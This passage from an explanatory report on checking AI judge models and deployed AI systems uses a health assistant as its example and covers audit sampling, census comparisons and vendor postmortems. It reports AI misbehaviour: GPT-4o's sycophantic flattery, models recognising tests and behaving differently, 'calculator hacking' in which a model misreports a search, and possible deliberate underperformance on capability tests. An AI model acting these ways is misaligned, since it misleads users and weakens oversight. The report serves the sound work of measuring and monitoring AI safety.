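Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on selected cases before relying on it. This should reveal a judge that gives everything the same score, but it cannot measure a small rate, because at a rate of 2% only about four of 200 random conversations would be flagged. Selected cases can also mislead. The new version of Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the cases built for the test, but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals, a difference that could be due to chance. So the health service would need both a small set of difficult cases and a large run on real conversations. The results also depend on the task. When the same two versions of Mistral Small scored 48 code-review items, the new one still distinguished good from bad, so figures from research proposals may not carry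 over to labels such as safe and unsafe.

A newer judge model may be no more accurate than the one it replaces. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on four sets of questions that people had already judged. Accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points between neighbouring releases, and none of the differences was statistically significant. An operator that switches judges to improve accuracy may therefore make its new results incomparable with earlier ones without any gain in accuracy.

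Yang and colleagues also point to the software around the judge. In one of their experiments, the program recorded the answer "A" whenever it could not read the judge's first verdict. If an operator changed such a rule, for example by counting unreadable verdicts as safe, its published rate could change even if the judge and the conversations stayed the same. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting how many verdicts the software could read and how it handled the rest.

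### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

When the system changes but the judge stays the same, testers can ask the old and new versions the same questions. The questions and the scoring can still distort the comparison. The best-known case is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These models are long out of date, but the dispute about them is still instructive.

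In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. The share of its programming answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "composite". In the programming test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as written, whether or not it solved the problem.

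Chen and colleagues later tested the models on a balanced set of 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would score, while GPT-3.5's improved. The critics were therefore right that one-sided questions had exaggerated GPT-4's decline, but a large decline remained. The March version of GPT-4 had classified most numbers of both kinds correctly, so it had not simply been answering "prime".

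For a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically, the new formatting marks caused a real failure, which the share of answers that ran as written correctly measured. But that share was the wrong measure of how well GPT-4 could program.

Researchers could extend the test to composite numbers because OpenAI still offered the March version under a dated name. Customers who asked for just "GPT-4" got whichever version was current. If the health service had used that name and logged nothing more specific, it could have seen its figures shift in June without knowing that the model had changed.

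## How can a continuous measure be checked when the truth is unknown?

A parallel run shows how far two methods differ, but not which is closer to the truth. To find that out, a statistical agency or an AI operator needs a better measurement of at least some of the same cases. Agencies have compared their registers with questionnaires person by person. The operator of the health assistant can ask clinicians to read a random sample of conversations, and use their answers to correct the judge model.

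### Finland's register census

In 1990 Finland became the second country, after Denmark, to take a census from registers alone. It prepared for ten years. *Vuoden 1990 väestölaskennan luotettavuus* (The reliability of the 1990 census; Heimonen 1994) describes a first comparison of registers and questionnaires in 1980. In 1985 the statistical office compared the two for the whole population, on whether people worked, studied or had retired. In 1988 it decided to drop the questionnaire.

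No single register shows a person's main activity, such as working or studying. Statistics Finland says it determines this from more than 20 sets of register data, using rules it derived from questionnaires. In 1990 it applied the rules in a fixed order. Anyone on the list of unemployed jobseekers counted as unemployed, whatever the other registers contained, and a student with an insured, taxable job counted as employed.

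To test the results, the office drew a sample of 20,000 properties and sent the residents the kind of form that earlier censuses had used. About 95% of the 72,818 people aged 15 to 74 in the sample answered. Staff then compared each person's answers with the register result and scaled the figures up to the whole country:

| Main activity, ages 15 to 74 | By the registers | By the questionnaire | Share of the register group that the questionnaire confirmed |
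|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2,332,200 | 2,305,700 | 93.2% |
| Unemployed | 141,000 | 148,800 | 68.9% |
| Students | 329,000 | 362,600 | 85.8% |
| Pensioners | 757,000 | 766,200 | 94.8% |
| Conscripts | 28,000 | 24,000 | 75.7% |
| Others | 164,000 | 144,500 | 50.5% |

The two totals for employed people differed by only 26,600, or about 1%. But the sources disagreed about whether 292,700 people were employed. Most of these disagreements cancelled out in the total, though they would still matter to anyone who used the registers to study which people had jobs. The registers did better on where people lived, placing 97% in the same dwelling as the questionnaire did.

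Some of the errors were in the questionnaire. The census counted anyone who worked at least one day in the week as employed, but many students with small jobs ticked only "student". The registers were usually right in those cases. The questionnaire also asked about the last week of December, when many people with regular jobs were on holiday.

The comparison was also not fully independent. When a form for a building or dwelling was missing, staff used the register's own data instead, which Heimonen acknowledges made the match look slightly better. For buildings and dwellings, the data-entry screens also showed the register values in advance, so a careless clerk could leave a wrong value in place.

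The original plan included interviews with about 5,000 households to establish the true answers as closely as possible, but the office dropped them to save resources. Without this third source, the study could measure how often the registers and the questionnaire disagreed but could not determine which was correct.

### Linking the 2021 census to administrative records

The ONS had a similar opportunity in 2021, when it held a census while developing population estimates from administrative data. It had built a large index of people from many government sources and applied rules to select those who probably lived in England and Wales. The ONS reported that the totals were broadly in line with the census, but the selection included too many people of younger working age and too few of older working age. The match also varied considerably between local authorities.

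Totals could not show which records were wrong, so the ONS linked individuals in the census and its coverage survey to the index. The exercise included about 463,000 respondents (ONS, 2023). *Linking of the 2021 Census to massive linked administrative data* reports that only 0.9% of the census records in the subsample were missing from the index, but 29.5% of the index records were missing from the census. The index therefore contained nearly all residents but also many other entries, and the quality of the estimates depended on the rules for removing those entries.

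The linkage was very good, but it missed between 0.3% and 0.9% of the true matches, so some people who seemed to be missing from the index may have been in it. An index record with no match in the census could also belong to a resident the census had missed.

ONS (2023) also compared several population estimates for June 2021. One simulated a future without a census by making no direct use of the 2021 census figures and using a stand-in for the usual coverage adjustment. This is a stricter test than comparing the census with an estimate that already uses it. An AI operator can do something similar by setting aside one month's clinician labels, estimating that month's rate from earlier audits, and comparing the estimate with the rate from the labels.

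### When both sources contain errors

Census and survey answers can contain errors, so a register that agrees with them may still be wrong. Bakker (2017) points out in *Assessing the quality of register-based population censuses* that officials collect much register information by asking people, as surveys do. When he linked a Dutch survey to registers, education was more accurate in the registers, but wages were more accurate in the survey.

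Statisticians can estimate the errors in both sources with models that treat the truth as a hidden quantity and each source as an imperfect measure of it. Bakker cites a Dutch study that used this approach to estimate how often people moved from temporary to permanent jobs. The rate in the data was more than twice the true rate, because a mistake in one period that is absent from the next looks like a change of job status.

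These statistical models can show how closely each source follows the truth, but they cannot detect when both sources are too high on average. Bakker concludes that determining the true level requires a small audit sample "of flawless quality". The same limit applies to AI judges. If two judge models overlook the same dangerous drug combination, they will agree, and a third trained on similar data may agree as well.

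### Correcting the judge model with an audit sample

The health assistant's log does not show which advice was unsafe, and hospital records can help identify only some of it. Harm may take weeks to appear in those records, and none will appear if the patient ignored the unsafe advice. Clinicians can judge the text, but at three minutes a conversation, they would need 50,000 hours to read the health service's million conversations a month, compared with 100 hours for a sample of 2,000.

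Survey statisticians have a method for combining a cheap measurement of every case with an expensive measurement of a few. It is called the difference estimator. The operator takes the judge model's rate for all *N* conversations and adds the average gap between the clinicians' labels and the judge's in a random audit sample of *n*:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i}_{\text{judge's rate, whole log}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in s}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)}_{\text{average gap, audit sample}}$$

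Here *ŷ* is the judge's label for a conversation and *y* is the clinicians' label, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and *s* is the audit sample. Suppose the judge flags 2.0% of the month's 1,000,000 conversations, and clinicians read a random 2,000:

| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Judge did not flag it | 2 | 1,958 | 1,960 |
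| Total | 34 | 1,966 | 2,000 |

The judge flagged 40 and the clinicians found 34, so the average gap is −6 / 2,000, or −0.3 percentage points. The corrected rate is 2.0 − 0.3, or 1.7%.

The judge makes the estimate more precise. The clinicians' labels alone would give the same rate, 34 / 2,000 or 1.7%, but their standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.29 percentage points, compared with about 0.16 for the corrected rate. The clinicians would have to read about 6,700 conversations to reach 0.16 without the judge.

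The judge helps because its rate for the whole log is known exactly. Suppose the sample happens to contain too many dangerous conversations, and the judge flags 50 conversations while the clinicians find 42 unsafe. The clinicians' labels alone would give a rate of 2.1%. But the judge flags 2.5% of the sample and 2.0% of the log, so the sample is unusual. The judge's rate in the sample is 0.4 percentage points higher than the clinicians', and subtracting that difference from its 2.0% rate for the log gives a corrected rate of 1.6%.

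The precision of the corrected rate depends on how often the judge and the clinicians disagree. In the first example, they disagree on 10 of the 2,000 conversations, and 34 are unsafe. If the judge had made 20 false alarms and 14 misses, it would still have flagged 40 conversations and the corrected rate would still be 1.7%. But its 34 errors would equal the number of unsafe conversations, and the standard error would rise to 0.29 percentage points, the same as without the judge. With more errors than that, using the judge would make the estimate less precise than ignoring it.

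### The same formula in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it as a way to use a model's predictions without assuming they are accurate, and noted that its estimate of an average is the difference estimator. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, compares the two formulas, traces the difference estimator to 1976, and argues that each field has neglected the other's work.

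A later version, PPI++, lets the operator give an unreliable judge less weight. Mozer shows that this too has an older equivalent in survey sampling. For the judge that made 34 errors, the best weight is about a half, which lowers the standard error from 0.29 to 0.24 points. Even a poor judge can therefore help a little if the operator limits its weight. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes the same point about opinion surveys, where predictions for individuals are often only modestly accurate but cost almost nothing.

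Survey statisticians also know that the method can go wrong, for example when it applies a single correction to groups in which the judge makes different errors. Suppose two versions of the assistant both give unsafe advice in 1.7% of conversations. The judge flags 2.0% for the old version and 2.6% for the new one, because it more often mistakes the new version's blunter style for unsafe advice. If the operator pools equal audit samples from both and subtracts the average error of 0.6 points, the estimates are 1.4% and 2.0%, and the new version looks more dangerous. Reading more conversations would not remove this bias. Subtracting each version's own error gives 1.7% for both.

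Mozer also warns that providers often update their models without notice. If one version of the judge labels the audit sample and another labels the rest of the log, the correction will reflect the errors of the wrong version. If an operator uses clinicians' labels to tune the judge, the judge will do better on those conversations than on others, so the operator needs fresh labels to measure the errors, or a method that repeatedly splits the sample into one part for tuning and another for testing.

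There is an alternative for operators that want to reuse an old audit. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the judge's rate with its sensitivity (the share of unsafe cases that it flags) and specificity (the share of safe cases that it passes):

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{judge's rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

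In the example, sensitivity is 32 / 34, or 94.1%, and specificity is 1,958 / 1,966, or 99.6%. Correcting for these rates again gives 1.7%. Lee and colleagues show that this correction stays unbiased when unsafe cases become more or less common after the audit, whereas the average gap may no longer apply. The correction requires sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and a kind of dangerous question that is new to the judge would change them. Its results can also be less precise.

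### Which conversations should clinicians read?

Clinicians need to review some unflagged conversations too, because the flagged ones can't show what the judge missed. The flagged conversations contain most of the unsafe advice, but reviewing them alone would reveal only that a fifth of the flags are false alarms. In the example, the judge missed 2 of the 1,960 unflagged conversations in the sample. That is only 0.1%, but it corresponds to about 1,000 conversations in the whole log. Because the sample contains so few misses, the true number could be anywhere from about 120 to 3,600.

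*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) shows that a sample check can miss wrong negatives. An annotator reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts on whether a text revealed a diagnosis and found 19 of 51 positive verdicts wrong, but none of the negative ones. The researchers later found 29 patients labelled negative even though the judge had cited evidence of their diagnosis. Failed calls to the model had created duplicate records, and 24 of the labels became positive after review.

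Clinicians should still read a larger share of the flagged conversations than of the unflagged ones. A simple random sample of 2,000 contains only about 40 flagged conversations, and the judge is wrong about these much more often than about the rest. Neyman's rule, from his 1934 paper on sampling, is to take more of the sample from groups that are larger and groups whose errors vary more. Here that means reading about 400 flagged conversations and 1,600 unflagged ones, which reduces the standard error from 0.16 to about 0.09 points with no extra reading.

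The operator must then weight the results by each group's share of the log. Clinicians would find about 16% of this sample unsafe, because flagged conversations make up a fifth of the sample but only a fiftieth of the log. Weighting brings the estimate back to 1.7%. If the clinicians find no misses among the 1,600 unflagged conversations, the usual formula will give that part of the estimate zero uncertainty, although the log could plausibly contain up to about 1,800 misses.

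Small groups may need extra sampling to check how well the judge works on them. If 1% of conversations are with recent immigrants, a random sample of 2,000 includes about 20 such conversations, too few to show whether the judge fails on these users' English.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman's rule impractical for most monitoring, because an operator has to label many cases before it knows how much the errors vary. An operator that audits every month could roughly estimate this variation from last month's results. The paper's method divides cases into groups and, within each group, gives those that look more likely to be errors a higher chance of selection. It was tested at Amazon on six datasets, all with ordinary classifiers instead of judge models. On images of handwritten digits,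 where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. The gains were usually much smaller, and on a breast cancer dataset, choosing cases by the model's scores alone did slightly worse than choosing at random.

Operators also need to know when to act. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that applies prediction-powered inference to a running system and raises an alarm when the system's average error passes a set limit. In the experiments, the method was quicker and more accurate than existing methods that used only labels or only predictions.

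### How accurate are judge models?

Recent medical studies differ greatly, even on the direction of the errors. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether a prompt could stop four models from giving confident answers when they lacked information. According to the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, the prompt cut the rate of such answers from 49.3% to 24.7%, a fall of 24.7 points before rounding. With a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, the fall was only 13.1 points.

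Three physicians then rated responses without seeing either judge's label. The main judge had flagged every response they considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. With the same error rates, a judge would flag about 46% of conversations in the health service's log when only 1.7% were unsafe. Afrasyab used difficult cases, so the judge would probably do better on everyday questions, but the result shows that a raw rate can greatly overstate harm when harm is rare.

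Afrasyab's first two review sets were of little use for measuring sensitivity because they were built around the judge's own labels and contained too few responses that the physicians found unsafe. A third set solved this with 72 responses chosen by type of case and prompt, without reference to any judge.

Other judges are too lenient. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave the top rating to 61 of 88 conversations, while medically trained annotators gave it to 42 after settling their disagreements. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), DeLucia, Huang and colleagues asked three judge models to find incomplete answers to patients. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the judges would have ranked them correctly 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians would still have had to review most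 of the dataset to catch 90% of the incomplete answers.

DeLucia and colleagues also found that when a judge and a clinician reached the same verdict, they rarely gave the same reason. A judge that agrees for different reasons may do well until the cases change. An operator therefore can't rely on an accuracy figure from another study, or from another task with the same model, and has to measure the errors on its own conversations.

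### When the clinicians disagree

The difference estimator moves the judge's rate towards the clinicians' decisions, so if they are wrong, the corrected rate will be wrong too. Lee and colleagues assume that people have already resolved their disagreements, but how much people disagree depends heavily on the question. In *TAF-MED* (2026), two physicians independently labelled 1,200 responses as safe, unsafe or borderline, and agreed on 92.2% of them. In the cancer study, two annotators agreed on the accuracy of the evidence in only 60.2% of conversations.

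A judge can look better than it is when human annotators often disagree, because the more they differ, the easier it is to match at least one of them. The cancer study's judge agreed with one annotator 64.8% of the time and with the other 62.5%, but with at least one of them 80.7% of the time.

High overall agreement between clinicians can be as misleading as high agreement between judge models. Suppose two clinicians each read all 2,000 conversations in the audit sample. Both call 26 unsafe, and each calls another 8 unsafe that the other considers safe. They agree on 99.2% of the sample, but they disagree on 16 of the 42 conversations that at least one of them calls unsafe. The rate of unsafe advice is 1.3% if both must agree and 2.1% if one is enough. A larger sample would not narrow that range, because it comes from the choice of standard and not from sampling error.

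The operator can ask a third clinician to settle the 16 disputed cases, and publish the range next to the final figure. It can also look for a pattern in the disputes. In *TAF-MED*, 73% of the disagreements involved the borderline category. The judge model also did worst on that category, although it matched the physicians' final labels 94.3% of the time overall. Clearer rules for borderline advice would probably help the physicians and the judge more than a better model would.

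Clinicians should make their first decision before seeing the judge's label, or they may leave its mistakes uncorrected, as a Finnish clerk could with a pre-filled screen. They also need an option to record that they cannot tell, as Afrasyab's physicians had. If they could not judge 40 of the 2,000 conversations, those would outnumber the 34 they found unsafe, and the operator would have to report them separately instead of counting them as safe.

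## What have tests missed that monitoring caught, and what can only tests show?

An audit sample can correct an operator's figures only once people are using the system. Before release, developers rely mainly on designed tests. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released changes that passed their tests but made their products worse, and both companies published accounts of what went wrong.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

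In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and reinforcing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had got through the company's checks.

OpenAI had tested the model on stored questions about maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were a poor guide to how the model would affect well-meaning ones. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users while the rest keep the old one, people seemed to like the update. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some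 time. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released it.

The A/B test missed the fault even though it used real people. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had also started to use the ratings as a reward in training, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. User approval therefore probably helped cause the fault, as well as helping to justify the release. In Zhang's model this was a relevance error, because an answer that people like may still be bad for them.

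The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Real use exposed within three days a problem that weeks of preparation had missed, but only because people interpreted the feedback differently the second time.

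OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before release and says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even if the A/B results look good. It has also tried a new form of monitoring that uses judge models to find conversations where the user's mood gets worse. OpenAI found that its models are about twice as likely to break its behaviour rules in these conversations. This method would probably be less useful against sycophancy, since people who are being flattered have little reason to sound annoyed.

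### Faults in the software around Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults in the servers that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 4 September |
| Wrong server settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors | 2 September |
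| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 4–12 September |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how the servers shared their work made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A user's follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

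Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, the score on a test sent through the same servers in early August would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Users began complaining that month, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late August.

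Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not read the faulty answers. The health service would have at least as much reason to restrict access to its patients' conversations. It could ask patients who report a problem for permission to read the conversation, but that would not help with faults that nobody reports.

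Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the live servers. This usefully combines testing and monitoring, because the questions stay the same and are answered by the system that customers use.

A similar problem occurred in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

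- On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning. Its tests had correctly predicted slightly worse answers and much shorter waits, but it misjudged which of these users cared about more. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.
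- On 16 April it told the models to keep their final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm.

User complaints started the investigation, but a designed test found the fault in the third change. Engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. An effect that small would have been very hard to isolate using complaints while the other changes were also affecting users.

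### The Epic sepsis model

The developer's figures can also be misleading when nothing has broken. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model in 2018 to warn American hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually rate such models by their AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

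Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between claimed and measured accuracy mainly to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition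 was not the one that mattered to patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on data from its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's reported 0.83 to 0.86. The study was also a parallel run, because the old version ran silently on the same patients. It scored 0.65 to 0.84, lower than the new version at every site.

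False alarms remain common. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's setting. As of August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the old one.

The choice of sepsis definition still affects the result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes running the second version for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores. The model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions was used. It also depended on the mix of patients. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency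 department. Two-thirds of all visits were by emergency patients who went home, and most of them were probably easy to distinguish from sepsis patients.

Hospitals often adopt such tools without checking them locally. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models scored lower and less consistently in outside studies than in the company's own figures. An audit on a hospital's own records can reveal this gap.

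### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the Epic model, a language model can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. A model can also look less safe than it is, if it misbehaves because it has inferred that nothing in the test is real.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to 12 models and asked them up to five questions about which was which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. They cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues that found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. Li and colleagues treat their own results as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may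 never consider the question otherwise.

Some models mention that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of one group's runs, and that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model has not recognized a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open-weight models to distinguish test questions from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model had recognized the test.

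Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models said they were being tested but behaved much the same. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high detection score therefore makes a test result harder to rely on but does not prove it wrong. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

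### Tests built from real conversations

Building tests from real use can make them more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of its GPT-5 series, and describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed identifying details, kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. Judge models then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the release, the researchers repeated the count on real traffic to check how well the first count had predicted it.

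When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.1% of the simulated conversations, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it flagged, compared with 98.9% to 100% of each set of conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular file often gave the conventional tests away.

The forecasts were good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so 7 times, about as often as chance. But the simulation was not clearly better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, and its average accuracy was no better. It came closer in 8 of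 the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1, however, the researchers found that the method would have revealed the same behaviour before release.

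These tests have the same coverage gaps as the logs they come from. The OpenAI data left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed the company to use their data for improving models. Regenerating replies can also leave traces of the old model. When Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine messages in real conversations, the style of the model that had written the rest still affected whether other models classified the conversations as tests.

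Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less. That is better than guessing, but not reliable enough for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

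The health service could use this method before each update by putting last month's questions to the new version and having doctors check a sample of the replies. This would not show how patients would respond to the new replies, because the rest of each conversation was with the old version.

### What only designed tests can show

Monitoring covers only what people ask. If no patient has asked the health assistant about a particular drug combination, the log can't show whether its advice would be dangerous, and neither can a test built from the log. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. The health service, with a million conversations a month, would encounter such a failure about once every ten months, and would learn of it only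 after a patient had received the advice. A doctor who suspects a problem with the two drugs can test for it directly by asking the assistant about them a hundred times in an afternoon.

Waiting for monitoring to find a problem is least acceptable when the harm could be enormous. OpenAI says it tests its most advanced models before release for the ability to cause severe harm, such as by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These tests can show that a model has such an ability, but they can't rule it out, because testers may ask the wrong questions or the model may deliberately do badly.

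Conditions also change while an operator is monitoring. Williams and colleagues found that a typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions in those months, so the variation had several causes.

A designed test can isolate the effect of an update by asking both versions the same questions. Suppose the old assistant gives unsafe answers to 20 of 1,000 questions and the new one to 30, with 18 questions in common. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.37, so it is unlikely to be chance. If each version had answered a different random set of 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.70 and the same difference could easily be chance. Each version would need about 3,500 questions to match the precision of the shared test. The result applies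 only to the kinds of questions in the test.

Monitoring can make a useful system look bad. Suppose a model correctly warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and prompt treatment prevents this in 60 of them. The records will show 60 false alarms. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* suggests that successful treatment might partly explain the low performance score in the 2021 sepsis study. The Michigan team's use of a different definition explains it more directly, but a hospital that looked only at the performance score could switch off a model that was saving lives. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, also warn that treatment given in response to a prediction distorts the outcomes used to judge it. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from clinicians,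 but this meant that no patient could benefit from them.

Comparisons between groups need both methods. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But Dutta and colleagues studied nearly 200,000 visits and had only 10 sepsis cases, under one definition, among patients they classed as multiracial or other. A designed test can include as many cases from a small group as the testers want. The health service could ask the same medical questions in fluent and in broken English, and any consistent difference in safety would come from the language. The service would still need real conversations to check whether the testers' broken English resembled what its patients write.

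| Question | Method that can answer it | Main weakness of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system cause harm in everyday use? | Monitoring, corrected with an audit sample | Testers choose the cases, so the failure rate in a test is not the rate in use |
| What is the worst the system could do? | Designed tests before release, although they cannot prove that an ability is absent | Monitoring reveals a rare disaster only after it has happened |
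| What effect did an update have? | A designed test with the same questions for both versions, plus monitoring for problems that nobody thought to test | In monitoring alone, changes in users and settings can hide or imitate the effect |
| Does the system treat different groups fairly? | Matched test questions, plus an audit sample with extra cases from small groups | Tests alone may not reflect how people in each group write, and ordinary monitoring may include too few of them |
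| Do the developer's figures hold for local users? | An independent audit of local records | The developer may have used different patients or a different definition |

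## How often should a system be checked, and what should trigger an extra check?

Test and audit results become less reliable as the system and its users change. How soon to repeat a check depends on how fast errors build up and how large a change the check can detect. England and Wales have good evidence on how fast errors build up, because each census shows how far population estimates have drifted over ten years.

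### How error builds up between censuses

Between censuses, the ONS builds each year's population estimate on the one before, so errors carry over. In 2011 the census-based figure was 464,000 people, or 0.8%, higher than the estimate carried forward from 2001, as Werran (2013) reported in *Councils have a higher population than previously calculated*. The ONS found that its 2021 estimate was instead too high, by 268,500 people, or about 0.5%.

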